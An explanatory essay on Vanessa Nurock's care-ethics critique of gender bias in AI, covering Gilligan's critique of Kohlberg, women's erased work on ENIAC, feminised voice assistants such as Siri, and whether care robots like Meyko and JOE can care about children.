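# Vanessa Nurock on gender, care and bias in artificial intelligence

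## Vanessa Nurock's work and the ethics of care behind it

Vanessa Nurock is a French moral and political philosopher who works on gender, care and new technologies. She is professor of philosophy at Côte d'Azur University, where she holds the UNESCO EVA Chair. She argues that gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is structural, meaning that it comes from the assumptions behind how people conceive AI systems, and that better data and a larger share of women in the field would not remove it. She also argues that a machine can do some of the tasks of care but cannot be concerned for anyone, and that it is risky to treat the two as the same.

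Both claims draw on the ethics of care, a moral theory centred on relationships, attention and dependence rather than impartial rules. It grew out of a dispute in American psychology in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Nurock had worked on that dispute for more than a decade before writing about gender in AI.

### From moral psychology to AI

Her early books deal with justice and moral psychology. Côte d'Azur University's *The Chair holder* lists a study of the American philosopher John Rawls (2008) and *Sommes-nous naturellement moraux ?* (2011), on whether human beings are moral by nature. In the same years she worked on Rawls's critics. *Éthiques et politiques du care* (Ibos, 2019), a survey of French research on care, records that she revised the French translation of *In a Different Voice*, by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, for its republication in 2008. In 2010 she edited a volume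 on Gilligan. Rawls built his theory of justice on free individuals with equal rights, whereas Gilligan began from people who depend on one another.

Nurock's work on technology began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Nanoethics*, Nurock (2010) found that none of the three main theories of moral philosophy, virtue ethics (based on character), consequentialism (based on outcomes) and deontology (based on duties), could settle on its own whether nanotechnology was acceptable. She also found that people tended to use these theories to defend views they already held. She then drew on moral psychology to ask whether nanotechnology could change the moral capacity itself. Some researchers compare this capacity to the capacity for language, since the human mind makes many moralities possible, as it does many languages, without fixing which one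 a person will have. Implants or nanomaterials that altered the structures of the mind could then alter the range of moralities open to people. If so, technology could affect people's ability to make moral judgments, as well as being something they judge.

Nurock raises the same worry about AI, even without an implant. According to Richard Brons, who reviewed her latest book in *A.I. doesn't care* for Ethics of Care, she fears that children who grow up with machines that imitate concern may not develop empathy, and so may lack the basis of moral reasoning.

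Nurock sets out her position on gender and AI in four texts. The article "L'intelligence artificielle a-t-elle un genre ?" ("Does artificial intelligence have a gender?") appeared in 2019 in an issue of the journal *Cités* that she edited. *¿Puede prestar cuidados la Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Can AI care?"; Nurock, 2020) was published in translation by a Spanish journal of labour relations when she taught at the University of Paris 8. It takes up part of her 2019 analysis and states her argument about care most directly. The table of contents of her book *Quelle éthique pour les nouvelles technologies ?* (Nurock, 2024) runs from nanotechnology through genetics to AI. Care was not among the theories she had weighed in 2010, but the 2024 chapter on nanoethics has a section headed "Nanocare". The publisher's summary of her next book, *Care in an Era of New Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*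 (Nurock, 2025), describes it as an ethics of care for a connected world, opposed both to stubborn resistance and to the faith that technology will solve everything.

### Kohlberg, Gilligan and the case of Amy

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, studied how moral reasoning develops by giving young people dilemmas, short stories in which two moral norms conflict. For Nurock, he used dilemmas because they have no right answer, which let him focus on the reasons people gave and leave aside what they chose. He sorted the reasons into six stages. In stages one and two, a child understands fairness through individual needs. Stages three and four rest on a society's shared conventions, and stages five and six on principles of equality and reciprocity that do not depend on any convention. Kohlberg had developed the scale using a sample of boys.

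Gilligan, who had collaborated with Kohlberg, published her objection in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Its second chapter, *Images of Relationship*, which a law review later reprinted (Gilligan, 2005), compares two eleven-year-olds in the same class. Both answered Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, about whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug his wife will die without, when he cannot afford it and the druggist will not lower the price.

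Jake says Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. The druggist can earn his thousand dollars later from someone else, but Heinz cannot get his wife back if she dies. Jake adds that a judge would probably agree, since laws contain mistakes. He finds the case "sort of like a math problem with humans".

Amy's answer sounds less sure. She does not think Heinz should steal the drug, but she does not think his wife should die either. She suggests that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug he might go to jail, and then his wife could fall ill again with nobody to get her more of it. So she thinks Heinz and the druggist should talk until they find another way, perhaps an arrangement to pay later. The interviewer repeats the question in several forms, which Amy takes to mean that her answer was wrong, and her replies grow shorter and weaker. On Kohlberg's scale,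 Jake scores between stages three and four, and Amy scores a full stage lower, between two and three.

Gilligan faults the interview. The interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act and assumed that theft was his only option, while Amy assumed that he must act and was working out how. Her reasoning is also coherent. She considers what happens after the theft, ties the wife's survival to her husband's freedom, and holds that the druggist does wrong by failing to respond to someone in need. She received no credit for this because the scale had stages for reasoning about rights and rules but none for reasoning about how to keep people connected.

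A defender of Kohlberg could reply that Amy changes the story. The druggist has already refused, and nothing in the story supports her trust that he would give way if he understood the consequences. This is a reasonable objection to her plan but a much weaker defense of her score, because Kohlberg meant to grade the structure of a child's reasoning, not its chances of success.

Nurock describes Amy as a girl who refuses to choose. The transcript differs slightly, because Amy does reject theft but refuses to accept that theft and death are the only options. This still supports Nurock's lesson from the case, that a dilemma limits people to two options and leaves no room for anyone who looks for a third. Nurock later uses the lesson to criticize "moral machines" such as driverless cars, because their programmers use dilemmas to find correct answers, which Kohlberg never did.

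Gilligan wanted to describe both Amy's and Jake's ways of thinking without ranking them, and Nurock likewise says that an ethics of care need not compete with other moral outlooks. Ibos extends Amy's approach by asking why the family has no health insurance and why Heinz is too poor to buy medicine. These questions turn Heinz's bad luck into a matter of justice and make care a political subject.

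### Tronto's distinctions

The political theorist Joan Tronto made that move in the 1990s. She recalls in *Demokratie als fürsorgliche Praxis* that she and Berenice Fisher had defined care very broadly, as everything people do to maintain and repair the world they live in, including their bodies, their selves and their surroundings, so as to live as well as they can. Tronto then divided care into four phases and later added a fifth. Uhde's (2014) interview with Tronto sets out the phases and the moral quality that belongs to each.

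| Phase | What it involves | Moral quality |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing that someone has a need | Attentiveness |
| Taking care of | Accepting responsibility for meeting the need | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Doing the work | Competence |
| Care-receiving | The response of the person who gets the care | Responsiveness |
| Caring with | Sharing out care among citizens as a democratic task | Trust and solidarity |

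Tronto separated the phases partly to show that different people carry them out. Someone with money can notice that an elderly parent needs help and take responsibility by hiring a carer, who then does the washing and feeding for low pay. In Ibos's summary, the first two phases protect the interests of the privileged, while people at the margins of society give and receive care. Tronto proposes "caring with" as an answer to this division. Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024) describe the shortage of care and the weakness of democracy as two parts of the same problem, so that neither can improve unless the other does.

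Nurock simplifies these distinctions. She speaks of caring about someone, caring for someone, the relation between the giver and the receiver of care, and caring with, by which she means attention to democratic structures. Two of her terms differ from Tronto's. Her "caring for", which she also calls "taking care of", means doing the tasks of care, so it covers the work that Tronto assigns to care-giving. Her "caring about" means concern for a person, whereas Tronto's phase begins with noticing a need. This difference matters for Nurock's claim that caring about cannot be automated. A sensor that detects a patient's missed dose notices a need in a thin sense, but saying that it is concerned for the patient is a much larger claim.

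### Gender, and why this ethics is feminist and not feminine

Nurock defines gender as socially constructed behaviour, often inherited from the past, that marks out two kinds of role, one feminine and one masculine, in a relation of unequal power. Gender in this sense belongs to roles, so a thing without a body or a sex can have one if people give it a gendered role. This can apply to AI, although it may seem genderless because, as Nurock points out, people use it both for work they regard as typically masculine, such as war, and for work they regard as typically feminine, such as looking after the sick. Euronews' *Does artificial intelligence have a gender?* (2023) cites her work among the studies showing that digital assistants often have feminine traits, starting with the voice and the first name.

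The same definition explains why Nurock calls the ethics of care feminist rather than feminine. A feminine ethics would be one that suits women or that a society expects of them. Nurock grants that societies often prescribe care to women, but she calls the ethics of care feminist because it rejects the structures and values of patriarchy and starts from a democratic demand. Gilligan explains this demand in an interview, Ethics of Care's *Carol Gilligan* (2011), where she says that everyone should have a voice and others should listen to it with respect. She adds that care counts as a feminine ethic under patriarchy but is a human one in a democracy.

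Nurock speaks of altruism without self-sacrifice for the same reason. In another interview, *Carol Gilligan*, the psychologist Gilligan recalls women who thought it was selfish to want anything for themselves and good to do what others wanted. She asked them why, if it is good to respond to people's needs, it is selfish to respond to one's own. An ethics that praised care but told women to efface themselves would fail that test.

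### Does care ethics tie women to care?

Many feminists have doubted that the distinction between feminist and feminine holds. Raïd (2014) states in *Le care, laboratoire des enjeux contemporains du féminisme* that a theory which restores the value of care by stressing how different women's voices are may bring back the division between women and men that feminism meant to erase. This is the charge of essentialism, the belief that women have a moral nature of their own. The title of the first French translation of Gilligan's book in 1986, *Une si grande différence* ("such a great difference"), did not help counter this charge.

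Some care theorists are open to the charge. In Ibos's account, Nel Noddings modelled care on the bond between mother and child and linked it to naturally feminine virtues. Sara Ruddick treated mothering as a social role, but she defended a society in which men and women have complementary roles, without asking how those roles came about.

Gilligan's case is better. She wrote in 1982 that she had chosen Amy to show a problem of interpretation, not a difference between the sexes. Amy wanted to become a scientist and Jake preferred English to mathematics, so neither child fitted the stereotype. In *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, Gilligan (2014) calls the "different voice" simply a human voice and draws on the psychologist Niobe Way's interviews with adolescent boys from many backgrounds. Most of the boys had wanted close friends they could tell their secrets to, and most lost those friendships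 during high school. One hesitated to say that a friend should be there for him because he did not want to sound "too sissy-like". The interviews show boys who had the capacity for care and learned to hide it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that care belongs to women by nature, though they cannot show how common care reasoning is in either sex.

Psychologists have disagreed about the separate empirical question of whether girls and women reason in terms of care more often than boys and men. Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies in 1984 and concluded that there were no sex differences in moral reasoning, which Diana Baumrind disputed. Larrabee (1992) collected part of the exchange in *An Ethic of Care*. If Walker was right, Gilligan lost some of her evidence that Kohlberg's scale put girls at a disadvantage, but her criticism of how the interviewer handled Amy would stand even if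 as many boys as girls answered as Amy did. Nurock's argument relies only on that criticism and the fact that societies assign most care work to women, neither of which depends on an inborn difference.

Raïd's difficulty is harder to answer because it concerns effects. A writer may deny that care is feminine by nature and still strengthen the association each time she illustrates care with a girl and justice with a boy. The philosopher Sandra Laugier, whom Ibos quotes, accepts the association as a fact about the present. She holds that the voice exists in everyone, and that people neglect it because it has mostly been women's and concerns work that mostly women do. Tronto offers more of a remedy. She explains the moral difference by people's position in society, including their class, and treats who does the caring as a question of justice. In her view, honouring care work is not enough if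 the same people go on doing it; others must take on their share.

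## How AI is built around men and its assistants modelled on women

Nurock finds that AI has the same division between people who decide and people who serve. Women disappear from the making of the technology, and companies give feminine names and voices to the machines they build for subordinate roles. She argues that both reflect a patriarchal view of the world, which assigns the important and "objective" work to men and the service to women.

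### The women of ENIAC

Nurock's historical example is ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer), which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. She writes that the photographs celebrating its success show eight white men, although women also worked on the project. One of these women, Betty Snyder, recalled that she was in none of the pictures. The army used one publicity photograph in a recruitment advertisement and cropped out the three women in it. The War Department's press releases credited a vague "group of experts" and named only three men.

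Nurock generalises from this that a job looks more like men's work as it gains value and as people come to see it as more objective. The change comes from the work's higher status, not from any loss of competence among the women. She calls this process masculinisation, or "virilisation".

The photographic record is more mixed than she suggests. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC Publicity Photo* shows two of the women, Jennings and Frances Bilas, beside two soldiers, and a university newspaper printed it in 1947. The recruitment advertisement was for soldiers, and the women were civilians. But the women missed out on credit at the time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the six women operators stayed out of view at the 1946 press showing, partly because their work counted as "subprofessional".

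The historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley agree that history has neglected women's work on ENIAC, but they dispute the usual account of what that work was. In Communications of the ACM's *Innovators Assemble*, they argue that "first programmers" is a poor description of the six women given that title, because their main job was to operate the machine. They plugged cables and set switches for each new task, ran decks of punched cards through it, and helped scientists work out how to configure it. The engineer Arthur Burks had already drawn detailed set-ups for calculating shell trajectories by the end of 1943, before the six joined in 1945. ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Errors in Isaacson's The Innovators* says that men designed the machine but a largely female workforce built it. More than fifty women worked on ENIAC in 1944 alone. Dozens threaded its wires and soldered about half a million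 joints, and their names survive only in accounting records and personnel forms.

This correction supports Nurock's argument more than it weakens it. By the 1960s, operating computers had become lower-paid shift work that ranked below programming. People who honour the six women only as programmers accept that ranking, and Haigh and Priestley object that they treat gender as important to history but not social class. Nurock similarly worries about campaigns that steer girls towards the "hard" sciences and imply that the humanities matter less, which she sees as masculinisation disguised as feminisation.

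ENIAC is a weaker example for the history of AI, because it shows who got credit for early computing but not how AI itself became a male field. The army wanted this general-purpose computer for artillery tables, and scientists also used it for weather calculations. Nurock places it at the origins of AI, as IEEE Spectrum does, but its designers were not trying to imitate intelligence, and AI became a research field only in the mid-1950s.

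### When women left computing

The historian Nathan Ensmenger has a similar view of computing as a whole. In *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014), he dates the masculinisation of computer culture to the late 1950s and 1960s, and notes that people first thought of programming as women's work. In popular versions of this history, women made up 30% to 50% of early programmers until men pushed them out.

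The historian Thomas Misa (2021), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, tested this account against attendance lists from six computer user groups and membership and conference lists from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. He used first names and titles such as "Mrs" to infer the gender of most of the more than 50,000 people listed, then compared the resulting counts with official statistics. Misa (2024), in *Women's Participation in Computing*, updated the comparison.

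| Date | Group | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | ACM members listed by first name | 7.6% |
| 1960s and 1970s | People at user-group meetings | rising to roughly 12–20% |
| 1970 | US computing workforce | 22.5% |
| Mid-1980s | US computing workforce | 38% |
| 2011 | US computing workforce | 27% |
| Reported in 2024 | North American computer science graduates | 22.9% |

Women's share therefore rose during the decades when men were supposedly driving them out, and fell only after the mid-1980s. Misa notes that the fall coincided with the spread of personal computers and with films that made the "nerd" a male hero, but he leaves its causes to further research. His lists are not a representative sample, and the 1970 census figure is higher than most of his counts, perhaps because employers sent their more senior staff to meetings. Still, he found no systematic data that put women anywhere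 near 30% to 50% of skilled computing staff before the 1980s.

Nurock's rule covers both the number of women in a field and the credit they receive. She writes that mixed teams became male as AI developed, and then explains that the history of AI was masculinised "in the sense that" it largely erased women. The years from 1965 to 1985 are evidence against the claim about numbers, because computing became a profession and its share of women grew. The decline since then fits that claim better. Misa's figures don't contradict the claim about credit, since a field can admit more women and still leave them out of its photographs.

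Figures on today's AI workforce support her view. The philosopher Alexis Elder (2022), in *Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism*, cites UNESCO's finding that women held 21% of technical roles at Google but only 10% of those in machine intelligence. Hullin, in *AI and gender*, cites a World Economic Forum figure that women make up 22% of AI professionals generally.

### The coded gaze

Nurock argues that the people who build AI shape how it represents everyone else. She draws on the "coded gaze", a term the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini modelled on the "male gaze" and the "colonial gaze". It describes how people with the power to code systems spread their view of the world through them. Nurock adds that these systems are prescriptive as well as descriptive. When a hospital or a court uses an algorithm to allocate resources, the view of the world built into it affects what people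 get.

Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru produced the best-known measurement of such a bias in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin type, and ran them through three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. The programs mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An average for all women would have hidden much of this gap.

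Those products are no longer current, and *Gender Shades* supports a narrower claim than Nurock's. She writes that with the facial recognition software police use, it is better to be a young white man than an older black woman. The study did not compare age groups, and it tested software that guesses a face's gender, which is a different task from identifying a person.

In speech technology, too, engineers have sometimes taken men as the standard. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, gives the example of the Votrax Type'N'Talk, an early device that spoke typed text aloud for people with disabilities. It could not produce a female pitch, so a woman who relied on it had to speak in a man's voice. Eticas Foundation describes a 2016 study in which Tatman found that YouTube's automatic captions were correct for 47% of women's words and 60% of men's. If one woman and one man were picked at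 random from her sample, the man had an almost 70% chance of having the more accurate captions.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Engadget's *Sexist computers* reports that, in a University of Edinburgh study of recorded telephone conversations, speech recognition software had more trouble with men, who said "umm" and "err" more often. Which sex the software recognises less accurately can therefore depend on the system and the kind of speech. All these results are too old to show how well current systems work.

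### The car that did not understand women

Nurock is more interested in how companies respond when a system fails than in error rates. Her example, from a 2011 article on *Time*'s website, is voice recognition in cars. Some hands-free calling systems worked properly only for men. Tom Schalk, a vice-president at ATX, which supplied such systems, suggested training women to speak louder and towards the microphone.

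Nurock adds that this would make a woman's voice more "virile" and commanding. Later in the article she goes further, writing that women were advised to masculinise their voices so that machines would find them worthy of obedience. This is her interpretation, as the advice she reports was about volume and direction, which would help anyone in a noisy car, and not about sounding like a man.

Her main point holds without the gloss, because the product failed women and the executive's remedy was to change the women. If he had thought of women as ordinary users, he would more likely have called the failure a defect in the product. The case also counts against the view that biased technology only reflects the society that made it, because women who took the training would have changed how they spoke to suit a machine designed around men.

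### Siri, Alexa and Cortana

Digital assistants obey their users' orders. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana all came with feminine names and, by default, feminine voices. Nurock observes that people almost immediately take these assistants for women because they think of assistance as women's work. She thinks the design reinforces the idea that housework is a feminine trait and also hides that work.

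The companies chose these voices deliberately. Amazon said it had tested many and picked the one that did best, according to Elder, while Microsoft thought a female voice suited a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant". A designer at Google imagined its assistant as a young woman from Colorado who had once been a personal assistant to a television satirist. Nurock draws on a 2016 article about Siri by Hilary Bergen, who told Hullin that voice assistants are "clearly modelled on female secretaries".

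The most notorious example is a line Apple wrote for Siri, which could answer a user who called it a bitch with "I'd blush if I could." Nurock calls the reply submissive. Following Bergen, she argues that programmers designed assistants to invite flirting even when it turned into aggressive harassment. In 2017 the journalist Leah Fessler tested four assistants for *Quartz* with sexual insults and comments. The other three assistants' replies to the same insult were closer to evasion than to Siri's coyness. Alexa answered, "Well, thanks for the feedback", Cortana said that this would not get them anywhere, and Google Home apologised for not understanding.

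Nurock praises UNESCO's 2019 report on women's digital skills, which took Siri's line as its title. By then, Apple and Amazon had toned down some of the worst replies after public criticism, but West, Kraut and Chew, who wrote the report, found problems that new replies would not fix. In Elder's summary, they argue that when an assistant with a woman's voice makes a mistake, users hear it as a woman's mistake and think of the stereotype of the "dumb secretary". Changing the voice is not enough, because companies write different scripts for male and female voices. The male scripts use more exact quantities, such as "one" or "five", while the female scripts use more personal pronouns and vague quantities, such as "a few". People in focus groups found a male voice reading a female script unsettling and untrustworthy. This is good evidence for Nurock's view that the bias is structural, since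 the scripts are gendered as well as the voices.

Some of this has changed. Microsoft has retired Cortana, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking users to choose. Newer chatbots often have no feminine persona, and when Hullin asked, ChatGPT answered, "I don't have a gender or a personal identity". But the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa, in Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, still finds that voice assistants "almost always default to female". Elder doubts that letting users choose a voice solves much, and compares it to terms of service that people click through without reading, which let a company shift the blame to the user.

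### How people respond to a feminine machine

Psychologists have known since the 1990s that a voice alone is enough for people to apply gender stereotypes to machines. In the experiments Elder reviews, people tended to rate feminine robots and AI as warmer and more likeable, and masculine ones as more competent. They were also more comfortable with a feminine robot doing care work and a masculine one doing technical work. Companies that want a likeable helper therefore have a commercial reason to make it sound like a woman, even if nobody there means to demean women.

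There is less evidence on how users treat these machines. Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment that compared a female-embodied agent, a male-embodied agent and a genderless robot. Sex was the focus of 18% of interactions with the female agent, 10% with the male agent and 2% with the robot. This supports Nurock's claim that gendered design affects behaviour. It also suggests that giving a machine any gender attracts sexual talk, and that a feminine one attracts more.

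Vijeyarasa's other figures are weaker evidence about gender. The Brazilian bank Bradesco reported that its feminised chatbot received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year, but nobody can tell how much the persona contributed without the total number of messages or a masculine chatbot for comparison. Nor can anyone tell how much gender contributed in a 2025 study that found abuse in up to half of exchanges between people and machines. None of these figures measures whether people who abuse a machine go on to treat women worse.

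### Assistants that listen

Nurock also objects to the assistants on privacy grounds. She borrows a comparison from Nora Ni Loideain and Rachel Adams, who liken the assistants to Echo, the nymph of Greek myth who could only repeat what others said and faded until she was just a voice. For Nurock, Echo exists to reflect male narcissism, and the assistants likewise reflect society's biases back to it. She adds a second feminine figure, the gossip who repeats everything she hears, because the assistants send household conversations and personal data to the companies that sell these products.

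The data would still be transferred if the voice were a man's, so the comparison does not by itself show that gender matters here. Elder suggests that it might, because people tend to see feminine machines as less capable of acting on their own and so may worry less about what a device with a feminine voice collects. This is plausible, but she presents it only as a possibility. Paquette (2023) makes a related argument in *L'assistante personnelle virtuelle, une prédatrice attentionnée*. She calls the assistants a diversion of care to predatory ends, because their protective, attentive manner makes it easier for companies to capture people's attention and data.

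The same worry may explain some of the abuse. Olya Kudina and Mark Coeckelbergh, whose interviews with users Elder discusses, found that people were often unsure when their device was recording or what happened to the recordings. Mocking Alexa could be a way to feel in control again. On this account, some of the hostility is aimed at the company, but because the persona is feminine, users still express it by insulting a woman.

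### Does abusing a machine become a habit?

Nurock grants that a robot is not a person and that people may not owe it politeness. But she is concerned about the effect on users, and asks whether people who get used to treating an assistant violently might "automate" attitudes they ought to condemn.

Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy make a fuller case in *The Smart Wife* (2020). They argue that smart home devices are taking over the role of the 1950s housewife as more women turn away from it, and that how people treat feminised devices will affect how they treat women. The historian of technology Rachel Maines, reviewing the book, found this largely speculative. She points out that people swore at machines long before machines could talk, and that her father-in-law, a millwright, was sure swearing made them work better. She also asks whether swearing at the robots in a car factory puts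 human car workers at risk.

Elder shares the critics' dislike of these designs but warns them not to base their case on such predictions. Many people were sure that violent video games made players violent, but researchers have found that link very hard to establish. Critics also show that companies exploit stereotypes their customers already hold, and stronger evidence of this makes it harder to prove that the devices make anyone more sexist than they would otherwise have been.

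Elder's own argument draws on *li*, the Confucian idea of ritual and etiquette. People inherit bad habits from their society, including sexist ones, and good manners interrupt those habits and make people think about how they treat others. An obliging assistant removes that interruption, so Elder would like assistants to object to abuse sometimes. She cites experiments by Qin Zhu and colleagues in which people took moral considerations less seriously when a robot did not react to them. By that standard, Google Home's polite failure to understand an insult is also a fault.

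This is a better argument than the prediction that abuse will spread, but it still needs some evidence, because whether smooth assistants make sexism harder to resist is also an empirical question. Elder is more convincing about harms that people can observe now. She retells a story from *Wired* about Catesby Holmes, whose husband used to scream at Alexa when it made mistakes. Holmes knew the machine had no feelings, but the screaming made her as anxious as hearing real people yell at each other, and she asked him to stop. He came to agree with her, partly because yelling at Alexa felt to him no different from yelling at a person.

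## Whether a machine can care, and what this means for care work

Nurock extends her criticism from machines that run errands to machines that look after people. Her examples are robots that do some of what parents do for children with chronic illnesses. She answers the question of whether AI can care by saying that caring is not its role, and she bases this answer on a distinction between the tasks of caring for someone and the concern involved in caring about them.

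Her argument makes four claims:

1. A machine can do part of the work of caring for someone, although the quality of that care is open to question.
2. A machine cannot care about anyone.
3. Designers build some machines so that caring for someone passes for caring about them.
4. The people who use these machines, above all young children, may therefore mistake a program for concern.

In a family, concern and the tasks of care usually go together, because parents look after a child they are concerned about. Nurock argues that one can exist without the other, and that a machine performs only the tasks.

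### Meyko and Robin

Meyko is a small blue figure that a French company launched in 2018 for children with asthma. The company's founder, Sandrine Bender, has asthma and found it hard to remember her daily treatment when she was young. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Meyko le compagnon des enfants asthmatiques* describes how an eight-year-old called Éloïse uses it. When her treatment is due, Meyko's face turns sad. She asks her parents for her inhaler and holds it near Meyko, which detects a tag on it. She takes the medicine, then hugs Meyko to confirm the dose, and its smile returns. Her parents use an app to set the times and follow the treatment, and can share the record with her doctor.

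Nurock objects that the child takes the medicine "to please" Meyko, a program that has no concern for her. Reminding a child about medicine is a task of care, but Meyko's sad face and smile make the reminder look like concern. The child may confuse its reminders with her parents' concern, especially if nobody else reminds her.

*Making New “New AI” Friends* (Cañamero and Lewis, 2016) describes Robin, a robot toddler with simulated diabetes, built on the commercial humanoid robot Nao. Cañamero and Lewis designed Robin to help children aged seven to twelve gain confidence in managing their own diabetes by caring for the robot. Robin's simulated blood glucose rises when it "eats" toy food and falls when it gets insulin. If the level goes too high or too low, Robin sits down and acts tired. The child then has to measure the glucose and decide whether to give insulin or something sugary.

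Nurock judges Robin more mildly. She describes it as a toy for the child to identify with, whereas Meyko lets parents delegate part of the monitoring. A child looking after Robin is also unlikely to mistake its behaviour for a parent's concern.

But Robin's designers also tried hard to make the robot seem like someone. They hung pictures of its "family" on the playroom walls and programmed it to ask for hugs. The adult who introduced it treated it as a companion, not an object. All 17 Italian children with diabetes in the pilot sessions showed concern for Robin, and two who played together made it a bed out of soft toys. Robin may lead a child to think that a machine needs her concern. Nurock's distinction applies less to this mistake than to the one Meyko may encourage, which is thinking that a machine is concerned for her.

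Nurock accepts that Meyko can relieve parents of sick children of part of their mental and practical load, and that this relief matters. She also accepts that such devices currently only support what parents do, although Meyko comes close to doing more than that. The problem would arise in full if a machine replaced parents' concern, or stood in for it from early in a child's life. So she is mainly warning about where these products could lead.

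### How well machines do the tasks

The evidence is better for JOE, a similar French robot for children with asthma. Brage, Jean-Daubias and colleagues write in *JOE* that the key words for the robot's makers were "child autonomy" and "parents serenity". The robot plays cartoons that show the child how to take each medicine, and an app notifies the parents after each scheduled dose whether the child took it.

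In *THERAPIE DIGITALE JOE* (2026), France's national health authority (HAS) reviewed the evidence for JOE, a digital therapy. In a randomised trial with children aged four to eleven, researchers compared standard treatment plus JOE with standard treatment alone, mainly by counting severe asthma attacks over twelve months. They could not show that adding JOE was better. A later, unplanned analysis suggested that it might reduce attacks in children aged seven to eleven with more severe asthma. HAS rated JOE a minor improvement on usual care, but made renewal of its listing after three years depend on a new trial in that group.

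Simpler reminders may provide much of the same benefit. HAS cites a pooled analysis of trials in adults and children with asthma, which found that digital aids improved how reliably people took their medicine by about 15%, and text messages alone by about 12%. The evidence is of low certainty and comes from separate trials that did not directly compare text messages with a robot. The result still matters for Nurock's argument because a text message has no face, and if it works nearly as well, designers could keep the relief for parents and leave out the show of feeling.

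There is also some reassurance about dependence on JOE. In the manufacturer's data on its own users, the main reason for stopping was that the child could now manage alone, and doctors can prescribe the robot for twelve months at most. A robot that families return once the child has learned the routine is far from replacing a parent.

It is less clear how much work these robots save. For JOE to give reminders, a parent has to scan each medicine, enter the doses and times, and keep them up to date. Hester (2024), in *The Automated Heart*, recalls that household appliances did not reduce the hours women spent on housework in the twentieth century, partly because people began to expect cleaner homes and more elaborate meals. She adds that "smart" devices create new chores, such as updating software and getting devices to work together. The JOE trial does not settle whether care robots save work,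 since its main measure was asthma attacks, not parents' time.

### Could a machine be concerned for someone?

Nurock claims that machines cannot care about anyone. Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, reject the assumption behind this claim, that care depends on inner feelings. They argue that people have caring relationships with one another, and with animals, without direct access to the other's feelings. In their view, care depends on behaviour. A carer must respond suitably to signs of vulnerability and give the other person good reason to expect that this will continue. They see no reason in principle why a robot could not do both.

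They infer too quickly from what people can observe to what people value. I cannot see a friend's concern directly, but I take her behaviour as evidence of it, and I would feel differently about her visits if I learned that someone had paid her for them. People can be wrong about another person's concern only if concern is more than the behaviour that usually shows it.

A functional account of concern is more demanding than theirs. It holds that to care about a child is to be in a state that makes one keep track of how she is doing, change other plans when she is unwell, and notice trouble that nobody said to look for. Even if caring requires no inner feeling, neither Meyko nor Robin cares about anyone. Meyko registers a tag and a hug, so a child who held up the inhaler, skipped the dose and gave the hug would presumably still get the smile. Robin is more sophisticated, but its four internal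 variables represent its own needs for food, company, rest and play, not the child's welfare.

It is harder to show that no machine could ever care. Nurock's 2020 article states this without much argument. Her 2025 book argues that caring about someone takes empathy, moral imagination and vulnerability, and that machines can have none of these. This account of the book relies on Brons's review for Ethics of Care. A functionalist could reply that a future machine might have something that serves the same function as empathy or imagination. Vulnerability is harder to give a machine, because a person who cares about a child stands to lose something if the child comes to harm.

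Responsibility raises a similar difficulty for Meacham and Studley. They admit that a responsible agent may have to be open to sanction, and that this may require a concern for its own continued existence, which perhaps only living things have. Their easiest solution is to drop responsibility as a requirement of care and rely on predictable behaviour instead. That would be a serious loss for an ethics of care, since taking responsibility for a need is one of Tronto's phases of care. Nurock's case against Meyko does not depend on settling any of this, because it needs only the much safer claim that Meyko itself is not concerned for the child.

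### Carers who hide what they feel

People can also care for someone without caring about them. Meacham and Studley point to research on nurses, who control their emotions at work and use a soothing voice to calm a frightened child, whatever they themselves feel. They ask why the same pretence should count against a robot if a nurse can do this and still give good care.

Nurock can accept the example, because she says that the two kinds of care need not go together. But the example shows that a lack of concern cannot be what makes Meyko objectionable, since many patients would be content with a competent nurse who felt little for them. The objection has to be to the confusion. Unlike Meyko, a nurse who feels nothing today may come to care about a patient next week. She can notice a bruise that is not on her list and be held responsible for ignoring it. A child who trusts the nurse's soothing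 voice is trusting someone who could respond to her as a person, which is not true of a child who trusts Meyko's smile.

The pretence also strains the nurse. Meacham and Studley cite findings that having to suppress real feelings contributes to stress and burnout. A robot that took over some of the cheerful reminding would spare a tired carer that effort, a benefit Nurock leaves out of her argument.

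### Do children mistake programs for concern?

Designers can elicit feelings from children. In the exploratory study *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), children tended to follow a robot's suggestions while working on a necklace with it, and its non-verbal signs of emotion seemed enough to make them behave with something like empathy. *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* compared ways of using a robot to help children manage their emotions, and the children who actively hugged it reported the most trust in it. Meyko prompts the child for a hug after every dose. Its makers may have intended the hug only as a pleasant way to record the treatment, but it could also strengthen the child's trust in the device.

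Attachment to a robot can last for years. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) reports on return visits to 19 families who had hosted a reading robot for preschool children in 2021. The children were between seven and ten and had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had the robot. Some used it for other things, such as playing music, and others kept it as a memento or passed it on with a small ceremony.

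The children did not necessarily take the robot for a person. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One pattern they identified was a "dual consciousness" about the chatbots. Robin's designers similarly saw some children talk to the robot almost without a break, although the children knew that it would not understand them.

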